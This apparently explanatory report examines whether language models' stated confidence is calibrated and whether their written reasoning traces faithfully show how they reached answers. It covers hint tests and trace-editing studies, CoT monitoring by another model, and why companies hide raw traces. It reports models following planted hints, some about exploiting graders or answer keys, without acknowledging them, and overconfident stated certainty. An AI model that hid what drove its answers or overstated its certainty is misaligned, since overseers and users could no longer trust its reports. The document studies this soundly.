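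### Where the figure comes from

Suppose the loan applicant asks a chat assistant a multiple-choice question about credit law. A language model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next piece, so a developer can read its probabilities for the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%, which might give B 82%. The developer can also ask the model the question ten times, since its answers vary at random, and count how many agree. If seven are B, agreement is 70%. Or the developer can tell the model to state how certain it is, in a number or a phrase, and it might write "95% confident". The model generates that figure as text, like the rest of the answer, so it may not match the computed probability or the agreement.

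Outsiders often can't see the probabilities that commercial models compute, and asking a question ten times costs about ten times as much as asking it once. Confidence is even harder to measure for free-text answers, because no single letter stands for the answer. A developer can average the probabilities of the words, but Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) point out in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that this average reflects how fluent the text is. Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead, because a model that has learned a mistake may repeat it every time.

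### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each group, and give larger groups more weight:

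ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.075 + 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.10. The assistant is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, but the ECE does not measure the direction of the error.

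ECE also doesn't measure whether the figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The assistant got 73 answers right, so if it had written "73%" beside every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the figures would not have helped its user decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect score is 1, and writing "73%" every time gives 0.5, the same as guessing. If all the answers within each group in the table have the same figure, the AUC across the whole table is 0.60.

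### How well calibrated are current models?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models' computed probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Models seem to be less well calibrated when they put their confidence into words. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 small and medium-sized open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Computed probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, phrases expressing confidence (converted to numbers using native speakers' ratings), and written percentages. The models tended to write percentages that were multiples of 5, and some wrote figures below 25% for questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

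That ranking may not hold for ordinary conversation. When Terranova and colleagues gave some of the models the same questions without the answer options, calibration was very poor for both phrases (ECE 0.49) and average word probabilities (ECE 0.54). Calibration was also better in English than in most of the other languages, so a figure that is right on average may mislead people who use the assistant in Hindi or Japanese.

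The largest commercial models differ a good deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

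More capable models aren't always better calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.27 for Gemini 3, the second most accurate model on its task of filling gaps in proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated, although it got only 41% right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which was worse than older Gemini models. Lower accuracy can also worsen a Brier score, so the comparison isn't purely about calibration.

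Stated confidence tracks accuracy more closely in models that reason before they answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between the two averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, though. A model that writes 99% when it is right 80% of the time, and 89% when it is right 70% of the time, has a perfect correlation but is 19 points too confident in both cases. In the same study, overconfidence grew as questions got harder.

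Training can reduce overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model to state its confidence after it finishes reasoning, rewarding justified confidence and penalising confident mistakes. After this training, the model stated low confidence for most of its remaining errors.

### Writing "certainly" when the answers vary

Calibration compares confidence with the facts, but an answer's wording can also be compared with the model's own uncertainty. To measure how well they match, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split an answer into separate claims and gave each claim two scores. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim.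 Another language model did the scoring, and its scores for hedging phrases broadly agreed with a survey of people.

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims

Suppose the assistant writes, "The bank must give you its reasons. The law dates from 1974." It states both claims without hedging, so each has a decisiveness of 1. None of the 20 further answers contradicts the first claim, so its confidence is 1. Eight give a different year, so confidence in the second claim is 0.6. The faithfulness score is 1 − (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8. The score would have been higher if the assistant had written "I think the law dates from 1974."

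The score doesn't depend on whether 1974 is correct. A model that gave the same wrong year all 20 times and wrote "certainly" would get a perfect score despite being badly calibrated. The method also assumes that agreement is the model's true confidence.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain then gets about 0.5. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions because they never hedged unless told to. The best score reached 0.70 when the models were told to hedge if uncertain, but they often hedged in the wrong places.

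*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset. Two methods designed to improve calibration made the wording much less faithful, so a developer can't assume that better calibration will also bring more faithful wording. Longer instructions that told the models to reflect on their own certainty worked better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%.

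A model might use "probably" differently from people but consistently, so that a regular user could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence when using it, again based on agreement among repeated answers, and used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing the phrase. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence also varied little from phrase to phrase. So a user who had learned what "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could easily misread it on another.

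### What readers take from the wording

The wording of a stated confidence strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". Some phrases with similar meanings had very different effects, with 52% relying on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% on "I'm quite sure it's". The reader's language may also matter. Terranova and colleagues found that Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to cautious phrases than speakers of the other languages in the study, though there were only seven to ten raters per language.

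In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked them to estimate the chance that each was right. When participants read the models' default explanations, they were generally too confident in the answers to multiple-choice questions. Their estimates were only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' computed probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations left out information that the developers could have shown.

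For other participants, the researchers varied the explanations' length and stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). Longer explanations and more certain wording both raised people's confidence, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

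Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's computed probability, for example "I am not sure" where the probability was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matched wording would help people judge answers, but the result is simulated, because nobody used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

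### Why an accurate figure may not improve decisions

If a system's confidence is calibrated, about one in ten of the answers it marks "90%" are wrong. The figure doesn't show which ones, but it can help the user decide whether to check. Suppose a thorough check costs $15 of someone's time and an undetected mistake costs $500. At 98% confidence, the expected loss from not checking is 2% of $500, or $10, so checking isn't worthwhile. If answers marked "98%" are right only 82% of the time, the expected loss is $90, and a user who trusts the figure will skip a check that was well worth making.

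Even people who respond sensibly to the confidence figure need a better alternative to the system's answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half saw a well-calibrated confidence figure, given as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

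Participants who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on it about equally at every level. But seeing the confidence figure didn't significantly improve the accuracy of final decisions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so their own guesses were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low. They mostly agreed with it already when its confidence was high. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence figures to be more useful to experts who know things the model doesn't. They also tried a chart of Shapley values in place of the confidence figure and found no sign that it helped people decide when to trust the AI, but only nine people saw it.

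In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, too, matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across those experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

People who can look things up may do better. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four questions. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

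| | No AI | AI without hedges | General hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with unhedged answers. They also made people less willing to use the system in future. The group without AI still did at least as well as any other, which is unsurprising given how often the AI was wrong.

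Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 44% to 52%, and when it was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%. These effects raise overall accuracy if half the answers are wrong. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower accuracy by about two points, so a more accurate assistant would have to hedge mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

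*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that developers can't expect to eliminate errors entirely, because models can't fully distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. It argues that developers should also aim for models that express uncertainty honestly. But a model's wording can't warn users about errors the model can't detect.

Designers can try to narrow down what users need to check by marking uncertainty on parts of an answer. In the large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer didn't increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking, which is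 risky when the model assigns high confidence to a false statement.

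## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A reasoning trace presents steps leading to an answer, which a confidence figure does not, but those steps may not be the ones the model used. The model writes the trace the same way it writes the answer, one probable piece of text at a time, and no part of this procedure copies the network's internal calculations into words. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding right answers, and the reward is the same whether or not the trace describes how the model found the answer. They seldom reward a model for describing its process accurately, because they would have to know what the model did to grade the description.

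The trace can still affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward, such as one the model gives when the loan applicant reads the answer and then asks "Why?" Many researchers nevertheless treat traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

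### The hint test

The best-known test plants a cause in the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. An invented item shows the steps:

1. Ask the model which US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit: (A) the Truth in Lending Act, (B) the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, (C) the Fair Housing Act or (D) the Bank Secrecy Act. It answers B.
2. Ask again, but add that a Stanford professor of consumer law believes the answer is A. It now answers A.
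3. Keep the case, because the answer moved to the hinted option. If the model had stayed with B or moved to C, the case would not count.
4. Read the second trace. If it argues that reasons for a refusal are a kind of disclosure, that the Truth in Lending Act covers disclosure, and that the answer is therefore A, it has left out the professor and counts as unfaithful.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

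Since only the hint differs between the two questions, it presumably caused the switch, although a model can also change its answer by chance.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased models by suggesting an answer or by putting a pattern in the worked examples before the question. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate a full account. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them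 less than 2% of the time.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Five kinds of text hint led to 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace depended on the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which each have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

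### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the tests, but the method of judging also affects the score. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in other ways. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

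| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
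| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differed most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. In 883 cases with this hint, the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement where Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened in only two. When a model mentions the professor's opinion in its trace, works through the options and then picks A, a reader can't easily tell whether the opinion decided the answer. The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B was first with the phrase search and panel (98.9%) and seventh with Sonnet (68.3%).

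Faithfulness percentages therefore can't be compared across studies that judged traces differently. The broader finding is better supported, since even under the more generous method, about one trace in six contained no acknowledgement of the hint. The kind of hint may matter as much as the model. Young cites tests by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

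### Influences that appear in the thinking but not in the answer

Reasoning models produce two texts, the trace and the answer written for the user. For 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched each text for words connected with the hint:

| | Answer contains a hint word | Answer contains none |
|---|---|---|
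| Trace contains a hint word | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace contains none | 0.5% | 11.8% |

On average across the models, about 87.5% of traces contained a hint word, compared with 28.6% of answers. In more than half of the cases, therefore, a user who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the trace at least touched on. The difference was largest for Step-3.5-Flash, where 94.7% of cases had a hint word only in the trace, and smallest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 19.6%. The trace and the answer often both mentioned the professor, but the answer seldom mentioned that the model had followed its own supposed earlier answer.

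The word search probably overstates how often the traces acknowledge the hints. For some hints it counted common words such as "source", "evaluation" or "consistent", which are more likely to appear by chance in a trace of thousands of words than in a short answer. Young suggests that the pattern is a side effect of training on final answers rather than deliberate deception, but the data aren't enough to tell.

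### Cutting, corrupting and paraphrasing the trace

Researchers use the hint test to find what a trace leaves out. They can also check whether the written steps affected the answer, by editing them and asking the model to answer again. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports four such edits, tested on a model with 175 billion parameters: cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake, rewording the trace, and replacing it with rows of dots.

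One question concerned a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. For this question, the written steps affected the answer.

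On other tasks, the edits changed the answer much less often. In the table below, a score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a higher score means it changed more often.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
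| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer the easy science questions without writing anything first, so its written reasoning made almost no difference. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers without making them more accurate overall. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the benefit came from its content and not from a code hidden in the phrasing.

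An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though, because the model may have either ignored the inserted mistake or noticed and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues also stress that each test can rule out only one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

One study found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning, or trace. On seven of eight tasks, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of how they were trained afterwards. The two findings may be compatible. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its trace from whether an error in the trace misleads it. A large model might add 264 and 964 correctly without a trace, yet still follow a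 trace that contains an error. The paper also finds that the difficulty of the task affects how much the trace matters.

Another kind of test edits the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to forget what one step of the trace states, then have it answer without a trace and check whether the answer changes. This tests whether the step matches something stored in the model, while cutting or corrupting the trace tests whether the model uses the written text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trained models to do better on one kind of test and measured them on the other. It found the two related but asymmetric, so a developer who improves one score can't assume that the other will improve as much.

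### When the model has already settled

A model may settle on its answer before its written reasoning trace ends, so that the rest of the trace doesn't affect the answer. To find when this happens, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) cut traces after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. They tested three models and kept only traces that had clearly affected the answer. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped within a single sentence and then stayed high. On average, the jump came nearer the middle of the trace than the end, though it typically came after 13–23% of the trace for Gemma-4-26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

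They then altered some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition mathematics. In one version, they cut each trace off at the jump and altered numbers in the part that remained. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the jump.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered before the jump | Same answer, altered after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
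| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, even when they contain phrases of doubt and rechecking. That seems too strong, because altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of answers. The comparison also favours their conclusion, since only altering the later numbers left the model an intact calculation to fall back on. Nor can cutting the trace show that the rechecking was a pretence. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total keeps their answer, but might have changed it if the first total had been wrong.

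In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activations. They compared it with a language model that read the written reasoning. On easy recall questions, the program could predict the answer much earlier than the language model could. On hard graduate-level science questions, they found what they call genuine reasoning. Backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the program's prediction had shifted a lot, which suggests that the written doubt often reflected real uncertainty.

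Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace can be true even if the model wrote it after settling on an answer. For example, the model might settle on B because it associates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with refusals, then give that as its reason. But the editing tests can't confirm such a trace, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

### Right answers after meaningless text

Writing out extra text may help a model even if the text contains no good reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which meaningless filler text kept much of the benefit of a trace on some tasks. One explanation is that every extra piece of text gives the network another round of calculation, whatever the text means. Lanham and colleagues, however, found that rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy. Useful traces also need not be readable. Young notes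 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reward alone without example traces to start from, mixed languages and wrote traces that were hard to read.

Wang argues that researchers should assume by default that a model's reasoning happens in its internal states and that the written reasoning shows only part of it. He makes an exception for systems in which the answer has to be computed from the text. If a model turns a question about loan repayments into a short program and ordinary software runs it, the program produces the answer. The user can check the program line by line, but it doesn't show why the model chose that program over another. Few open-ended questions can be turned into programs.

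A right answer is therefore poor evidence for the written reasoning that precedes it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) tested this in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* with their own measure. They identify which earlier steps each step logically needs, then estimate how much the model's probability for that step also depends on the other earlier steps.

unfaithfulness = dependence on steps that the trace does not use as support / total dependence on earlier steps

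Suppose a trace lists an applicant's home state, 50 points for income and 8 points for the balance, and then adds 50 and 8. If three quarters of the sum's dependence comes from the two figures and one quarter from the state, unfaithfulness is 25%. In mathematics and multi-step questions, higher unfaithfulness went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

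### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that traces don't always reflect how a model solved a problem, but objects to distrusting them in general for that reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) test this objection experimentally in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that any account in words must leave out most of what a network computes, so a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false.

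Researchers first repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning traces failed. They then ran other tests on the failed traces, such as replacing the trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the failed traces passed another test.

Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. To measure each route, they combine questions and traces from different runs, and record the probability of the hinted answer:

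direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, trace written with hint) − p(original question, original trace)

In the credit law example, suppose the model gives A a probability of 5% with the original question and trace. Adding the professor to the question but keeping the original trace raises it to 20%, a direct effect of 15 points. Pairing the original question with the trace about disclosure raises it from 5% to 65%, an indirect effect of 60 points. Most of the professor's influence then passes through a trace that never mentions him. In the small models, traces that omitted the professor had an indirect effect on every task. When the hint was an answer in the question's attached data, the direct effect was usually larger.

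So these traces helped to produce the answers. But a user who read the trace about disclosure would think that the model had changed its view of the law on the merits, and would not learn that a different professor could have led it to a different answer. The trace is faithful if "faithful" means that the written steps helped to produce the answer, but not if it means that they include whatever made the difference. Under either definition, the omission matters to someone deciding how far to rely on the answer.

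Zaman and Srivastava also had models write many traces for the same question. With 16 traces, one of the small models had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, which they take as a sign that the traces are incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its traces would reach about 89% in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally sees one trace. For the other small models the chance stayed below 50%, and for less obvious hints the extra traces hardly raised it. The language model that judged the traces was also unreliable, although the results of the other tests held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only traces with no words from the hint.

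### When the task needs the trace

A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suspected that this was why models so often left hints out of their written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B on mathematics problems that they couldn't solve without help, and gave them clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the models had to solve a puzzle inside an exchange of emails and add four to the result.

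METR measured the difficulty of each clue by asking each model to solve it without written reasoning. It called a clue trivial if the model answered correctly at least 99% of the time, and said that a clue required a trace if the model did so at most 1% of the time. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model. Among 21,272 traces in which the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

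That figure depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a trace passed if it contained every major step of the reasoning or acknowledged the clue. METR illustrates this with the clue "7 + 8 × 2" and an imagined trace in which the model attributes the numbers to a dream, multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes because it includes the calculation, even though it misleads the reader about where the numbers came from. Under the stricter rule that a trace must acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tended to ignore the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make the models use them. That prompt may have encouraged the models to mention the clues as well.

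METR argues that most safety work does not require full faithfulness, and that a trace is better seen as a scratchpad than as a report. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar view from Levy and colleagues, who call the trace an "externalized computational state". A scratchpad can reveal a lot to a reader without describing everything that happened. In METR's test, another model, o3, received the problems and the traces but not the clues, and had to judge whether the solver had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used one and 96.2% of the cases where the solver had not.

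Such a detector is less useful when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 traces used a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 376 of the others, so roughly four in five warnings would be false. The results also come from models released in 2025. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

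### Explanations written after the answer

None of the editing tests works on an after-the-fact explanation, because changing it can't change an answer that came before it. Researchers instead check whether the explanation fits the model's behaviour in other cases. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites 2023 work by Chen and colleagues, which found that models' explanations of themselves readily convinced people, but that how convincing an explanation was didn't correlate with how well it let people predict the model's behaviour. Persuasiveness is therefore not a reliable guide, but the explanations can still contain information, since such explanations improved predictions in the tests by Mayne and colleagues.

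*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the same idea to define faithfulness for reasoning traces. Researchers take the factors that a trace presents as decisive, change them in the question, and run the model again. The trace is faithful if the model then behaves as the trace implies. Developers could also train models to report on themselves accurately by rewarding them for passing this test, without knowing what happened inside the network.

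A user can try a rough version of this test. Suppose the assistant advises the applicant against applying for a loan and explains that her $4,000 balance is too low. She can open a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier explanation, and ask the same question with a balance of $20,000. If it still advises against applying, the low balance does not fully explain the advice. If the advice changes, her balance mattered, but other details may have mattered too. For example, the assistant might also have reacted to a remark in her question that her brother thought applying was a bad idea. To find out, she would have to remove that remark and ask again.

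## What happens when users are shown the reasoning, in full or in summary?

Most people who use a chat assistant see only a summary of its raw reasoning trace, a line about what the system is doing, or nothing before the answer. Companies choose between these options partly for reasons that have little to do with explaining the answer. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people benefit from seeing more.

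### What products show

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it hid the raw trace and showed users a model-written summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why. The company wanted to be able to monitor the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. It thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so it did not want to train the trace to follow its policies or please users. A trace without that training might contain things that OpenAI didn't want users to see. OpenAI also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and to make up for some of them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

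The monitoring argument is somewhat persuasive, because a company that shows raw traces to its customers has a reason to make them presentable, and a model trained to produce presentable traces might learn to leave out whatever readers dislike. Hiding the trace from users could therefore help keep it faithful, but then users can't check it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison wrote that, as a developer who builds on such models, he was unhappy with the decision. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

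Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read its trace. OpenAI released its own open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show the raw trace to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal instructions the developer meant to keep private. The programmer Armin Ronacher regretted in August 2026 that companies usually hide their models' traces. He added that the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

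Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes three settings. None of them returns the raw trace.

| Setting | What the developer's program receives |
|---|---|
| Summarised | A summary of the trace, which a different model writes |
| Updates (in beta) | Short notes between an agent's actions, such as "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call" |
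| Omitted | No reasoning text |

Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, developers received summaries of the model's reasoning by default. With newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, they receive no reasoning text unless they ask for it. The display can also be empty because the model produced no reasoning trace, which may happen on a simple request.

Anthropic says that summaries help prevent misuse, and that leaving out the reasoning text altogether lets the answer start sooner. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes further restrictions as protection against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1* warns that without progress notes, users may go minutes without an update from an agent.

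OpenAI and Google also seem to show summaries of the reasoning (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down that users can open (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Too Much?*). Many users may never open it, whereas most experiments show people the reasoning directly.

### What a summary can lose

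A trace may leave out something that affected the answer, and a summary may leave out something the trace included. Suppose an assistant advises the loan applicant not to apply, partly because she mentioned her brother's doubts. If those doubts appear in the trace in 80% of such cases, and in the summary in half of those, she will read about them only 40% of the time.

A summary can also make the reasoning look more certain than it does in the full trace. Suppose the trace goes back and forth between two laws and ends in a guess. "Compared two laws and chose the relevant one" might pass as a fair summary, but it would leave out the guess. The applicant would have more reason to check the answer if she saw the trace.

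Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, and on an easy problem they may preserve everything a reader needs. Its guide gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, where the summary includes these steps:

1. 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
2. 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
3. 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A reader who knows the method can check every line of a worked solution, whether or not the model's internal calculation went the same way. But Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that the hidden reasoning is far longer and more detailed than the summaries users see, which can miss its substance. Developers pay for the whole trace, so they can compare its length with the summary's and estimate roughly how much is missing, but they can't tell whether the missing part mattered.

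### Logic questions with a trace, a summary or neither

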